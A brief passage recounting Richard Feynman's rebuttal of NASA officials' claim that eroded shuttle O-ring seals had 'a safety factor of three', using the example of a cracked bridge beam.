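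NASA officials justified accepting the seal erosion by claiming "a safety factor of three", because it had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Feynman replied with the example of a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built for, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.
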